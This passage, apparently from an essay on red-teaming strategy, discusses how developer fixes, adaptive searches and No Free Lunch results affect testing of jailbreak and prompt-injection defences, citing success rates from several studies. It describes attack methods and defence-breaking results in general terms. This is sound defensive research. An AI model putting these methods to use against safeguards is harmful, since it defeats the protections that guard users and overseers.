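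The same calculations apply to strategies. A tester who chooses among three strategies at random has at least a one-in-three chance of using one the opponent failed to prepare for. The tester has to keep the choice secret until the opponent can no longer change the target. The tester still depends on a prior within the chosen topic or strategy.

### When developers fix what testers find

Most developers aren't trying to hide failures, but they do fix the ones that testers report, and this changes which strategy is best. Suppose a target has 100 failures. Strategy A finds 80 of them, while strategy B finds 30, including 20 that A also finds. The developer fixes everything A found. Of the 20 remaining failures, A finds none and B finds 10, so B is now the better choice even though A found more failures before the fixes.

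Real fixes are rarely this neat. If a fix blocks only the reported prompts, strategy A may still find close variants that work, but a fix that removes the underlying weakness could make A useless. Fixes can also create new failures. Still, if developers have been fixing what a strategy found, its past success rate will tend to overstate its future value.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) shows the effect on AI agents. One defence, which detects and removes planted text that tries to redirect the agent's task, cut the average success rate of such attacks from 15.0% to 2.4%. For attacks that planted a different kind of false belief, the rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%. A tester who used only the first kind of attack would think the agent had become about six times as safe.

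Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting the search to each defence. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but many of the original evaluations had used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose searches that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose from gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and also held a contest with over 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time.

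An adaptive search also gets many more attempts than a fixed list, so some of the gap in this comparison comes from the extra attempts. Results against one defence show the effect of knowing the design more clearly. That defence runs the model a second time on a hidden dummy task to check for planted instructions. The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information about how the defence worked.

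Defences that only add instructions to the prompt blocked particular inputs, but Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the types of attack that worked. A list of old attacks can therefore become worthless while the search that produced it remains useful, provided the tester reruns the search on the new version.

People also found failures that the search missed. In a selected set of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants as a group succeeded in all. The group result combines the strategies of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the search.

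Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a defence that stopped 94% of injected instructions from a fixed set and 87% of those from attackers built to break it, so the share that got through roughly doubled but stayed low. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it. Checking for a known secret is probably much easier than recognising harmful content in general, and Nasr and colleagues broke all the detectors they tested.

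*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) considers tests with old attacks valuable as a baseline, but warns that they leave out what an attacker who knows the defence would do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which concerns attacks on image classifiers, had already recommended designing a new attack whenever the defence changes. It also suggests running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. If two attacks each succeed on half of the images, together they might succeed on anything from half to all of them, so the combined success rate can't be worked out from the separate ones.

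If a tester uses a bandit, results from before a fix should count for less than results from after it. But a changing target doesn't by itself favour any particular strategy. Wolpert notes that his results extend to functions that vary over time.

### Free lunches in contests

When a contest against an opponent decides the score, some strategies are better than others on average over all functions. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) considers a player who practises for several games and then picks one move, the "champion". An antagonist then makes the reply that is worst for the player. A developer who tests several defences against several attacks and then releases one defence is in a similar position. Attackers will use whatever works best against it, including attacks the developer never tried. The developer's final score therefore depends on more than the results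 they have seen, which violates a premise of the No Free Lunch theorem.

The smallest example in the paper has two moves and two replies, which can stand for two defences and two attacks. Each defence either holds or breaks under each attack, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. A defence is secure only if it holds against both attacks. Suppose the developer tries the second attack on both defences, and the first defence breaks while the second holds. Four functions fit these results. The first defence is insecure in all four, and the second is secure in two. Releasing the second defence is therefore better, even if the developer considers all 16 functions equally likely.

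The result of one attack still gives no information about the other. The advantage comes from counting the attacks already tried towards the final score. The developer knows the first defence has lost, so they can also stop testing it.

The order of testing matters too. Suppose there are ten defences and ten possible attacks on each, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the developer can run only ten tests. The developer could try all ten attacks on one defence and release it unless its worst score is below the average worst score of an untested defence, in which case the developer releases an untested one. By Wolpert and Macready's formulas, the released defence then has an average worst score of 0.123. Trying one attack on each defence and releasing the one with the highest score gives 0.100, hardly better than the 0.091 from choosing without any tests. The concentrated search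 is better only on average. In Wolpert and Macready's simulations, it did at least as well as the spread-out search on fewer than three-quarters of all functions.

Service and Tauritz later presented another free lunch of this kind in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*. These advantages apply when choosing which defence to release, but a red-teamer looking for the first failure in one fixed target is scored only on the test results, so all strategies still tie on the uniform average. Wolpert and Macready show that strategies also tie in an arms race where species evolve in response to one another without ever selecting a champion, as long as the same situation never recurs.
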